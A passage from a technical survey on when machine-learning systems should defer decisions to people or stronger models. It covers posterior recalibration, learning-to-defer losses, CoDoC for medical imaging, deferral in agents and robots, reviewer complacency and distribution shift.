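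Recent papers extend the idea in other ways. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) replaces the likelihood with the forecasting loss over many time steps. Some of its losses made long-range forecasts more accurate, but one of these gave worse interval coverage than an alternative on several systems. The paper recommends choosing the weight of the KL term on held-out data when coverage matters. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) uses the loss to decide which cases to label next, so the posterior improves through better data. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) applies a similar bound to language models, with a utility that rewards efficient reasoning.

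### Correcting the posterior with simulated data

Another way to improve the posterior makes no use of the deferral cost. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, rely on the fact that exact posteriors are calibrated, on average, for data simulated from the model. One version of their method works like this:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a dataset with it.
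2. Run the approximate inference on the simulated dataset.
3. Divide the distance between the posterior mean and the true value by the posterior's standard deviation.
4. Repeat many times and compute the standard deviation of the results.

With exact inference, the scaling factor would be about 1. If it is 2.5, the approximate posterior is too narrow, and the method makes it 2.5 times wider. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel.

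Cai and colleagues first narrowed an exact posterior by a factor of 3, and the method estimated the factor as 3.08. They then applied variational inference to the overall mean in the eight-schools model, using 1,000 simulated datasets. The method made the intervals about 2.5 times as wide. A factor of about 2 would have been enough to correct the width alone. The extra widening compensated for errors in the posterior mean, which varied in direction across datasets.

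The method corrects one quantity at a time, which limits its use for deferral. In the two-parameter example, where the parameters have a correlation of 0.9 under the exact posterior, it would correct both variances from 0.19 to 1 but still leave out the correlation.

| Input | Predicted error, exact | Predicted error, mean-field | Predicted error, mean-field with corrected widths |
|---|---|---|---|
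| (1, 1) | 18.1% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| (1, −1) | 3.4% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

With a deferral cost of 5%, the system now defers both inputs. This removes the dangerous mistake on (1, 1) but adds an unnecessary deferral of (1, −1), and no threshold can separate the two inputs even now. Applying the correction to each input's score would solve this, but the system would have to keep hundreds of fitted posteriors and run every new case through them.

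*Bayesian Score Calibration for Approximate Models* (Bon, Nott and colleagues, 2023) learns a shift and a matrix that rescales all the parameters together, so it can restore correlations. The method typically needs only about 100 simulated datasets, while one earlier method used around a million. It also checks how often the corrected posteriors contain the true values in the simulations, which can warn users that the correction has failed. But for a large network, the matrix would be too big to store, as a full covariance matrix would be.

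Cai and colleagues also show that recalibration can distort even an exact posterior if the simulated parameters are drawn from the posterior instead of the prior. Researchers might draw from the posterior because a prior often includes values that the real data rule out. In Cai and colleagues' example with a single observation, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Recalibration changes these to 0.75 and 0.61, which makes the posterior overconfident. Bon and colleagues draw from a widened version of the approximate posterior, but they prove that the resulting error in their weights disappears as the dataset grows.

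A neural network can also learn to produce posteriors directly from simulations. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) shows that these posteriors can be overconfident too, and adds a training penalty that favours caution.

All these methods check how accurately the posterior is computed, but they can't detect a misspecified model because they simulate every scan from that model. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) restricts a Laplace approximation to a limited number of directions and chooses that number by interval coverage on real held-out data. This choice responds to misspecification, but a single number can't correct the intervals for the older machine's scans without also changing those for the other scans.

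*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the variational posterior and corrects the averages used in the decision by importance sampling, which weights each draw by the ratio of the exact density to the approximate one. In the two-parameter example, the approximation is too narrow along the ridge, so these weights would have infinite variance and a few rare draws would dominate the average. Cai and colleagues also note that reweighting fails in high dimensions.

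### A better posterior against a trained selector

*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two remedies on deferral itself. The models answer questions about photographs, such as whether a pedestrian light shows "walk". The main ones are two sizes of BEiT-3, which picks from 3,129 possible answers on the VQAv2 dataset.

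To get a posterior, they trained with IVON instead of the standard optimiser, AdamW. For each question, the system draws 64 sets of weights and computes the average probability $\mu$ of the top answer and its standard deviation $\sigma$ across the draws. The confidence score is $\mu - \sigma$. If two answers have an average probability of 90% but standard deviations of 2% and 15%, their scores are 88% and 75%, so the system defers the one scoring 75% first.

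Chow's rule would need only $\mu$ if the posterior were exact, so subtracting $\sigma$ is already a small correction to the decision rule. The subtraction makes the score systematically underconfident, so Wieczorek and colleagues measure calibration with $\mu$ alone.

The comparison method was a selector that Whitehead and colleagues introduced in 2022, a small network trained on top of a frozen model. In the table, coverage at 1% error is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate on those questions at or below 1%. The penalised score gives up to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a deferral and −100 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a deferral cost of about 1%.

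| Model | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Coverage at 1% error | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary training | 73.60% | 0.041 | 18.55% | 8.65 |
| Base | Variational posterior | 73.79% | 0.018 | 24.66% | 13.90 |
| Base | Ordinary training with selector | 74.26% | 0.010 | 26.53% | 14.67 |
| Large | Ordinary training | 78.59% | 0.039 | 32.15% | 17.80 |
| Large | Variational posterior | 78.89% | 0.018 | 37.05% | 23.21 |
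| Large | Ordinary training with selector | 79.45% | 0.011 | 39.53% | 26.15 |

The posterior achieved about three-quarters of the selector's gain in coverage for the base model and two-thirds for the large one. All the methods are still far from perfect ordering, which would let the base model answer about 74% of the questions at 1% error.

The selector's lead is hard to interpret. Wieczorek and colleagues say that the selector needs an additional training phase, but they don't say which labelled questions it was trained on. The models with a selector are also 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ones. A selector that only decides when a frozen model should answer can't change the answers, so part of its lead may come from a better underlying model.

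Much of the posterior's gain came from the training rather than the 64 draws. For the base model, a single pass with IVON's mean weights raised coverage at 1% error from 18.55% to 21.98%. Averaging 64 draws raised it to 23.87%, and subtracting $\sigma$ raised it to 24.66%. For the large model, the corresponding figures were 32.15%, 35.35%, 36.00% and 37.05%. The single pass is less dependable on NLVR2, a smaller dataset where the model judges statements about pairs of images. The large model's coverage there fell from 41.14% to 31.07% with the mean weights, but rose to 49.24% with the full method.

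An ensemble of three ordinary models did almost as well as the variational posterior on VQAv2, with coverage of 23.66% for the base model and 36.95% for the large one. The ensemble needs three training runs but only three passes per question.

### Recalibration, thresholds and harder questions

On NLVR2, temperature scaling cut calibration error from 0.059 to 0.011 for the ordinary base model and from 0.031 to 0.009 for the variational model. Coverage at 1% error stayed at 11.61% for the base model and 23.36% for the variational model, as expected for a task with only two possible answers.

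Vector scaling, which adjusts each possible answer separately, helped on VQAv2. Coverage at 1% error rose for every method, from 18.55% to 20.84% for the ordinary base model and from 24.66% to 25.25% for the variational one. This contrasts with the results behind Rabanser and Papernot's warning, so the effect seems to depend on the task. Vector scaling also narrowed the gap between the two models by more than a quarter and takes little compute, so it is a sensible baseline for any new posterior.

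The coverage figures are somewhat optimistic because Wieczorek and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test set. When they instead chose thresholds that gave a 1% error rate on validation data, the error rate on the VQAv2 test set was up to 1.23%. The highest rate for the variational posterior was 1.20%, so better uncertainty estimates did little to prevent the overshoot. A certified threshold would be stricter and would lower coverage.

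They also mixed in questions from AdVQA, a dataset of harder questions about similar photographs. The table gives the large model's coverage at 1% error.

| Share of harder questions | Ordinary training | Variational posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

The variational system kept most of its advantage over the ordinary one, but neither could answer many questions once half of them were hard. Questions about numbers were affected most. At that mix, the variational system answered 0.2% of them and the ordinary system answered none. These figures assume that a new threshold is chosen for each mixture using the test labels. A system that kept its old threshold would answer more of the hard questions and exceed the error limit.

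### What each remedy costs, and whether it can be reused

A decision layer needs labelled cases that the model hasn't seen, but training it takes little computation. Improving the posterior can take much more. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that their loss-calibrated variational inference was roughly 10 times slower than the standard version. IVON added only 0.8% to the training time of the smallest model that Wieczorek and colleagues tested and 4.2% to that of the largest. However, it needs more careful tuning than AdamW, and the full method runs the model 64 times per question.

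A more elaborate posterior can work less well than a simpler one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a robot model with 550 million parameters. This took about 5 hours per saved model in each round of training. An ensemble of two models took less time, and its uncertainty tracked the robot's success rate much better.

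Training also has to stop at the right time. Wieczorek and colleagues found that overfitting reduced coverage at low error rates first and accuracy last, so training until accuracy peaks may damage the deferral score. They chose the stopping point by average coverage at error rates of 1–5%, which brings the deferral task into training without changing the objective.

A loss-calibrated posterior is tied to one deferral cost, so if the cost rises from 5% to 10%, the hospital has to run the inference again. Training a classifier on a utility-weighted loss causes a related problem. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows that the best output of such a model is a set of rescaled expected utilities, not probabilities, so Chow's rule can't use it directly. The paper suggests using predictions and outcomes to estimate which utilities the model's output reflects, then comparing them with the intended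 ones.

Improving the posterior's probabilities avoids this problem, because the hospital only has to move the threshold when costs change. Gopalan and Hu show that only perfectly calibrated predictions can be taken at face value in every decision task without loss. A layer can also adapt to a new cost if it outputs a well-fitted score, but not if it outputs only "act" or "defer". *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) offers decision calibration for a chosen class of costs and decision rules as a compromise.

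### Using both

The two remedies can work together. A better posterior can reduce approximation error even for kinds of cases that nobody has labelled, while a decision layer can use labels to learn where the model itself is wrong. The simplest combination would keep the score $\mu - k\sigma$ and fit only $k$ to labelled cases. Wieczorek and colleagues fixed $k$ at 1 and left training a full selector on the variational model to future work.

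Their results for the base model fill three of the four cells that such a test needs:

| Training | Coverage at 1% error, model's own score | Coverage at 1% error, trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.55% | 26.53% |
| Variational | 24.66% | Not tested |

The missing figure would be about 32.6% if the gains were additive, and closer to 26.5% if the selector already corrects everything that the posterior improves.

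For a fair test, all four systems would need the same labelled data, including the questions used to train the selector. The systems without a selector could use those questions to train the model further. The answers within each row should be identical, so that a difference in coverage can't come from a difference in accuracy. The ordinary model should get a comparable computing budget, perhaps as an ensemble, since the variational model would otherwise benefit from its 64 passes per question. The thresholds should be set on separate labelled questions.

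The test should also include the harder questions. The posterior kept much of its lead on them, but Wieczorek and colleagues don't report whether the selector did. If the selector lost its advantage there and the posterior kept its own, the combined system would depend most on the posterior for the questions where the selector had the fewest training labels.

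## Deferring to people and to stronger models

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral, whoever receives the case. But receivers, such as radiologists, also make mistakes, more on some cases than on others. Replacing the fixed penalty with the receiver's error rate changes which cases the system should defer. Even an exact posterior over the model's parameters can't supply that rate, because it contains no information about the receiver.

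### When the receiver can be wrong

Let $e(x)$ be the model's probability of error on a case, $h(x)$ the receiver's probability of error on the same case, and $c$ the cost of asking, on the scale where an error costs 1. The cost of asking covers a person's time or the fee for calling a larger model. Acting has an expected loss of $e(x)$ and deferring has one of $h(x) + c$, so the system should defer when

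$$e(x) - h(x) > c$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which $h(x) + c$ is the same for every input. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same kind of cost, a multiple of the expert's error plus a constant.

Suppose the radiologist who reviews the batch of scans has these error rates:

| Kind of scan | Cases | Model's error | Radiologist's error | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
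|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| Older machine | 200 | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| Damaged | 100 | 30% | 28% | 2 |

If deferring to the radiologist carries a 3% penalty, only the older machine's scans are worth deferring. The model's predictions are most uncertain on the damaged scans, but the radiologist can barely read those either.

The choice matters more when reviews are scarce. If the batch arrives in one day and the radiologist has time for 200 reviews, the hospital could choose the scans in several ways:

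| Scans chosen for review | Who gets the 200 reviews | Total errors, including the radiologist's | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 57 | 5.7% |
| Highest predicted error | 100 damaged, 100 ordinary | 54 | 3.0% |
| Highest true error | 100 damaged, 100 older machine | 49 | 2.4% |
| Largest difference, $e - h$ | 200 older machine | 45 | 5.1% |

The last policy makes the fewest errors in total, but 41 of the 45 are in scans that no radiologist sees. The hospital could avoid this trade-off by retaking the damaged scans.

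A daily limit also determines how many errors a review must avoid to be worth doing. With 250 reviews, the last 50 would go to damaged scans, where each review avoids 0.02 errors. One more review would also avoid 0.02 errors, so a review used elsewhere should avoid at least that many. If some reviews take longer than others, the hospital should rank scans by errors avoided per minute of review. It can't rank scans that haven't arrived yet, so it has to set a threshold from past days and decide what happens when the queue is full. If the system accepts the overflow scans without review, the safeguard is weakest on the busiest days.

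### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system on past cases that include the receiver's answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as an extra label and train one network to output a probability for every label, including that one. They train it on a smooth substitute, or surrogate, for the error count:

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{m = y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

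Here $y$ is the true label and $m$ is the expert's answer. The first term rewards probability on the true label, and the second rewards probability on "defer" whenever the expert was right. The surrogate is consistent, which means minimising it over all possible functions gives the best decisions.

Suppose a scan has a 90% chance of being benign and a 10% chance of being malignant, and the radiologist is right about such scans 95% of the time. The best outputs are these three numbers divided by their sum, 1.95, which gives 46.2% for "benign", 5.1% for "malignant" and 48.7% for "defer". The system defers, which is correct if asking the radiologist has no downside. The radiologist's accuracy has to be calculated from the "defer" output, as 0.487/(1 − 0.487) = 0.95. If training leaves that output at 55% instead, the same formula gives an impossible accuracy of 122%.

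The distortion grows with the number of experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this loss, a case that five experts all get right has six times the training weight of a case they all get wrong. The paper instead uses separate outputs, with one set of probabilities for the labels and an independent probability of being right for each expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, separate outputs beat the shared version in all 36 matched comparisons. They would also let a hospital change the penalty $c$ for asking an expert without retraining, because it could subtract $c$ from each expert's estimated probability of being right.

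Training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and a simple classifier can't fit both. A classifier trained alone would probably fit neither group, but one trained jointly with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This is efficient, but it is a poor safeguard if the expert is unavailable, because the classifier never learned to handle the larger group.

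Two-stage methods freeze the model and fit only the deferral rule, so they suit a posterior that already exists. The smooth loss from Mao and colleagues' two-stage method adapts easily. If $z$ is 1 when the model is wrong and $w$ is 1 when the receiver is wrong, the loss becomes

$$z\,\log(1+\exp(s)) + (w + c)\,\log(1+\exp(-s))$$

and the best score is $s = \log\big((h + c)/e\big)$. With $c$ at 3%, the older machine's scans still get a score of −0.47, so the system defers them. The score for the damaged scans rises from −1.79 to 0.03, and the system now narrowly keeps them.

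Uncertainty can still be useful to a learned rule. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added uncertainty information to learning to defer in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the share of patients deferred fell from 69% to 36%, while the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) stayed at 0.96.

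All these methods need the receiver's answers on past cases, which can be expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier work generally assumes these answers are already available, and sets a budget for collecting them during training.

### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a two-stage layer for medical imaging. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for commercial diagnostic models that a hospital can't modify, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). The layer needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, but it never processes images.

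From these it estimates and smooths the distribution of scores for each combination of opinion and diagnosis. It then computes an "advantage function", which compares the model's accuracy with the clinicians' at each score. The system defers wherever the clinicians have the advantage, usually in a middle range of scores. A weight sets the relative importance of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

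The smoothing matters when there are few cases of disease, because many different bands then fit the past data equally well. CoDoC and a plain search for the best band gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a smaller American dataset.

The score comes from an ordinary classifier, not a Bayesian posterior. The table shows sensitivity and specificity, in that order, for four of the comparisons.

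| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

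In the UK data, CoDoC reduced the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The headline result was a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%. The US test set had only about 30 cancers, so detecting or missing a single one changes sensitivity by about 3.3 percentage points.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of the five commercial models. To find out why the other two didn't benefit, Dvijotham and colleagues trained the layer directly on the test set and allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely beat the models alone, so no rule based only on those confidence scores could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check before buying a deferral system.

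All of this evidence comes from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, state that the research was not done in real clinical settings. The clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work and might read a scan differently if they knew a model had declined to decide. CoDoC also has no certified limit on the error rate on accepted cases, though a hospital could add one with separate held-out cases.

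*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system, from 2025, that applies the idea to staging liver fibrosis. It reduced the number of assessments radiologists had to make by 73.7–92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis, a difference that makes deferral worthwhile. These results also come from test sets.

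### Systems that act in sequence

CoDoC makes one decision per patient, while software agents and robots make many in a row. Four projects from 2026 add deferral to such systems. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang) calibrates models that choose where to click on a screen. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues) lets a small language model pass individual steps of a task to a larger one. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues) stops a simulated robot from acting when all its options look unsafe. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues) gives a method for deciding when a robot's control model should hand a task to a stronger one.

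| System | Score | Bayesian? | What the system learns for deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGround, February | Spread of ten sampled clicks | No | A threshold, from labelled clicks |
| ReDAct, April | Perplexity of the small model's chosen action | No | A threshold, from the number of deferrals |
| BOKBO, May | Predicted chance of a safety violation | No | A small neural network and a threshold, from simulated violations |
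| Keller and colleagues, October | Variance of a Gaussian process | Yes, over functions | Which inputs resemble the training demonstrations, with no outcomes |

None of the four trains a decision layer on top of an approximate posterior. BOKBO trains a decision layer but has no posterior. Keller and colleagues have a posterior variance, but they don't train a layer on outcomes.

#### ReDAct: deferrals that change later scores

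Perplexity is low when the small model gives a high probability to each piece of text in its chosen action. Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and chose the threshold that would have deferred an average of 5 steps per task. In use, however, the larger model's actions lead to situations that are absent from the calibration data and have different perplexity scores.

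With perplexity as the score, the systems made between 2.9 and 3.7 calls per task, short of the target of 5. The change in scores can't be the only reason for the shortfall, because a baseline that deferred steps at random fell short by a similar amount. For one small model, Qwen3-80B, the baseline's 1,487 calls over 400 tasks imply about 18 steps per task, compared with 24 in the calibration runs. Help from the larger model probably shortened the tasks. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest recalibrating with deferral switched on until the number of calls matches the target.

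Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of the tasks alone and 80.8% when it could defer to GPT-5.2 based on perplexity. GPT-5.2 completed 78.3% alone. With random deferral, Qwen3-80B completed 77.0% using slightly more calls, so most of the improvement came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. The perplexity-based deferrals clustered late in the tasks. Qwen3-80B's perplexity often rose only after it had made a mistake, which is too late for a safeguard if the mistake can't be undone.

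#### SafeGround: a limit that ignores the receiver

SafeGround samples ten clicks from the model for each instruction and groups them into regions of the screen. The uncertainty score is high when the clicks are scattered or split between two likely targets. The model's weights stay fixed, so the spread reflects randomness in its output, not differences between parameter settings.

SafeGround sets its threshold with the same binomial calculation as *Learn then Test*, but it picks the most permissive threshold that passes and doesn't correct for the number of thresholds it tried. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated 95% confidence, although the average error rates in the tests stayed below the limits.

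Those limits were very loose, from 34% to 50%. At 34%, Holo1.5-7B with deferral to Gemini 3 Pro clicked correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. The pair did better than either model because they fail on different cases. A stricter limit doesn't always help, since Gemini is wrong almost half the time. With another model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, tightening the limit from 38% to 34% lowered the pair's accuracy from 54.7% to 53.7%. The difference is small, but the receiver-dependent rule predicts such a drop when a system defers cases it would have handled better itself.

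Wang and colleagues give mistaken payment approvals as a reason to want deferral. An error limit of 34% is far too high for those.

#### BOKBO: disagreement that measures the wrong thing

The robot in BOKBO generates several candidate actions by adding random noise to one proposed action, and a scoring function picks the best. A small network then predicts whether that action would use too much force, based on the camera images, the robot's position, the task and the action itself. If the prediction is above a threshold, the robot doesn't act.

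This check reduced the share of executed actions that broke the force limit from 8.6% to 3.1%, at 80% coverage. A plain threshold chosen on held-out data did almost as well on average (3.4% at 79% coverage), but its results varied more between data splits.

Singh and colleagues also tried using the disagreement between the candidate actions as the score. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise and almost none with violations. Unlike draws from a posterior, which disagree where the data leave the parameters uncertain, these candidates disagree because of the added noise. When the candidates came from the model's own output probabilities, disagreement became somewhat informative, though less so than the trained network.

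The theorem's guarantee is a limit on the share of executed decisions that are unsafe, but the threshold rule supports only a weaker one, a limit on the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If 80% of decisions are executed, a 5% limit on the share of all decisions allows 6.25% of executed decisions to be unsafe. In the main tests, the theorem's limit held on 86% of the data splits.

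BOKBO also doesn't specify who or what should handle a deferred case. Singh and colleagues envisage a fallback policy taking over on a real robot, but they tested only in simulation. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a bottle still needs a safe way to put it down.

#### A Bayesian score for robots

Keller and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the internal features of a frozen robot model. Their score is the posterior variance, which is close to 0 for an input like those in the training demonstrations and close to 1 for an unfamiliar one. If there is only one demonstration and its similarity to the new input is $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is roughly $1 - k^2$, so a similarity of 0.5 gives about 0.75. The calculation doesn't use outcomes, so the score measures unfamiliarity rather than the chance of failure.

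They tested the score by referring the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger model and measuring the actual change in success, which can be negative. On their scale, 0 means no better than random referral and 1 means the best possible choice in hindsight. The better version of the score reached 0.51, against 0.48 for disagreement between two separately trained models, which takes much more computation. But counting the training demonstrations for each task reached 0.52. Within a single task, after ten rounds of extra training, the better version reached only 0.11.

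The score was more useful when Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the camera images or instructions, reaching 0.46 within tasks compared with 0.40 for the two-model method. The stronger model had trained on the same kinds of alterations, so it could often handle them. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded 50% of the time, while the original model never did. But when something partly hid the target object, the stronger model did 9 points worse than the original. A layer trained on past outcomes could learn such differences, with the variance as one of its inputs.

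### Small risks over a long task

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Certifying a rate that low takes 2,995 accepted steps without an error.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. The chance of at least one error could range from 1%, if errors always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. Some errors are harmless. In the ReDAct calibration runs, GPT-5.2 judged 36% of the small model's steps to be unhelpful, yet the small model completed about two-thirds of its test tasks.

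It is therefore better to certify whole tasks. If a system completes 59 independent tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of tasks, regardless of how the steps within each task depend on one another. The tasks have to be typical of later use, and deferral has to be switched on during the test so that the results include its effect on later steps.

Deferrals to people also add up. A larger model can easily handle three or four per task, but a person who supervises a hundred tasks a day would receive several hundred requests.

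### Reviewers who approve without checking

A busy reviewer may approve the model's answer without checking it. Suppose the reviewer really checks a share $v$ of the deferred cases and accepts the model's answer for the rest. The receiver's effective error rate is then $v\,h + (1-v)\,e$, and the system should defer only when

$$v\,(e - h) > c$$

If the radiologist checks every deferred scan from the older machine, reviews avoid 6 errors per 100. If the radiologist checks only 40% of them, reviews avoid 2.4 errors per 100, fewer than the 3 needed to justify asking. Under the rule, the model would then stop deferring, but a hospital that wants a safeguard should instead get the radiologist to check more of the scans. Radiologists are strongly tempted to skip checks because the model is right about 92% of these scans.

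The liver fibrosis paper warns that showing radiologists an AI's result can bias them without their noticing, while senior radiologists may favour their own judgment. One remedy is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the model's. Another is to mix in cases with known answers, so the hospital can estimate how often reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

### Outcomes that nobody records

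The rule also needs current values of $e$ and $h$, which are both hard to measure in deployment. Accepted scans may have no recorded outcome, and for deferred scans the hospital may record the radiologist's answer as the truth. The radiologist's measured error rate is then zero by definition, and a layer trained on those records will defer too much.

Independent outcomes such as biopsies help, but doctors order biopsies mainly for suspicious cases. In one of CoDoC's US datasets, 13,780 of about 14,150 exams had no biopsy. The dataset counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days, so if a radiologist missed a cancer, the reading would usually have counted as a correct all-clear. The UK data were less prone to this error because they included 39 months of follow-up.

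Random audits can fill some of the gap. If the hospital sends a random 5% of the accepted scans from the older machine to a second reader, it will check 10 scans per batch. After 20 batches, it should have found about 16 errors in 200 scans. If the true error rate were only 5%, the chance of finding 16 or more would be about 4%, so the hospital would have good evidence that it should be deferring these scans under its original 5% deferral cost. The audit must choose scans at random and not by predicted error, since the system accepted these scans because their predicted error was 2%.

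## Unfamiliar, changed and hostile inputs

Random audits can show that the predicted error is wrong for the kinds of scan a hospital already receives. When a new kind arrives, the system has to use corrections learned from other scans to accept or defer it before anyone has audited a scan of that kind. A correction that was right for the other scans can make the system's decisions about the new kind more dangerous.

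### A correction that backfires

In the two-parameter example, the mean-field posterior gives the same score variance, 0.38, to a familiar input, (1, −1), and an unfamiliar one, (1, 1). The exact variances are 0.2 and 3.8, respectively. If a developer recalibrates the model to match the exact variance on familiar cases, they multiply the variance of every input by 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53.

| Input | Variance: exact | Variance: mean-field | Variance: rescaled | Predicted error: exact | Predicted error: mean-field | Predicted error: rescaled |
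|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), familiar | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| (1, 1), unfamiliar | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 18.1% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

With a deferral cost of 4%, the original system defers on both inputs and the rescaled system acts on both. Deferring on 1,000 cases counts as 40 errors. Acting on 1,000 familiar cases produces 34 errors, so rescaling saves the equivalent of 6. Acting on 1,000 unfamiliar cases produces 181 errors, so rescaling adds the equivalent of 141. Rescaling therefore does more harm than good if more than about 4% of cases are unfamiliar. A test on familiar held-out data would show the gain but not the harm.

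This illustration uses an unusually strong correlation and treats the exact posterior's predicted errors as the true ones. It applies most directly to layers that rescale everything by one factor, such as a posterior temperature. A more flexible layer would do no better here if it received only the predictive distribution, which is identical for the two inputs. A layer that also received the input could tell the two inputs apart, but it wouldn't learn from familiar cases what to do at (1, 1).

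The danger also depends on the direction of the correction. If the posterior were overconfident on familiar inputs, recalibration would widen every variance and push (1, 1) towards deferral. Recalibration is dangerous when the model is too cautious on familiar inputs, because it then narrows every variance and makes deferral at (1, 1) less likely. Odgers and colleagues prove that mean-field linear regression is, on average, too cautious on familiar inputs.

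In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in ordinary networks without a posterior. They trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs on X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from another. Both networks were underconfident on the first system's validation images, so temperature scaling gave temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82, which raise confidence. On the second system's images, this scaling raised the average confidence in wrong answers for both networks and both diseases, in one case from 72% to 76%, while calibration error barely changed.

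The agreement across all four settings is limited evidence. With yes-or-no predictions, any temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. The temperatures also came from only 202 images, which Zhang and colleagues had already used to choose the best version of each network. But these temperatures can still have a large effect on which answers a fixed threshold accepts. At the lowest one, a system with a deferral cost of 5% accepts answers whose original predicted error was as high as 10%.

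Recalibration also transferred badly in tests on other kinds of image. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibrated models can be worse calibrated than uncorrected ones under severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, found that a temperature fitted on clean images barely changed the calibration error on degraded images.

### When the ordering changes

A new threshold can make up for a shift that changes only the probabilities, but not for one that changes the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot saw accuracy fall further below what perfect ordering would give on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, on artificial two-dimensional data that they sheared, rotated or moved, and on Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. They conclude that the classifiers become confidently wrong and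 recommend combining deferral with a more robust ranking or a way to detect shift.

But a larger gap doesn't prove that the ordering got worse. Suppose noise doubled the true error of every scan. The true ranking would still be the best possible one, but at 70% coverage its gap to perfect ordering would grow from 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, because the accepted scans would be harder. Showing that the ordering had changed would require measuring the ranking error separately. Even with the ordering unchanged, the hospital would have a problem, because its error rate on accepted cases would have doubled.

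### Learned deferral and plain uncertainty in eye screening

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tests whether trained deferral rules cope with changed inputs as well as simple uncertainty thresholds do. It uses 101,442 retinal photographs from a glaucoma screening dataset, about 3% of which show the disease.

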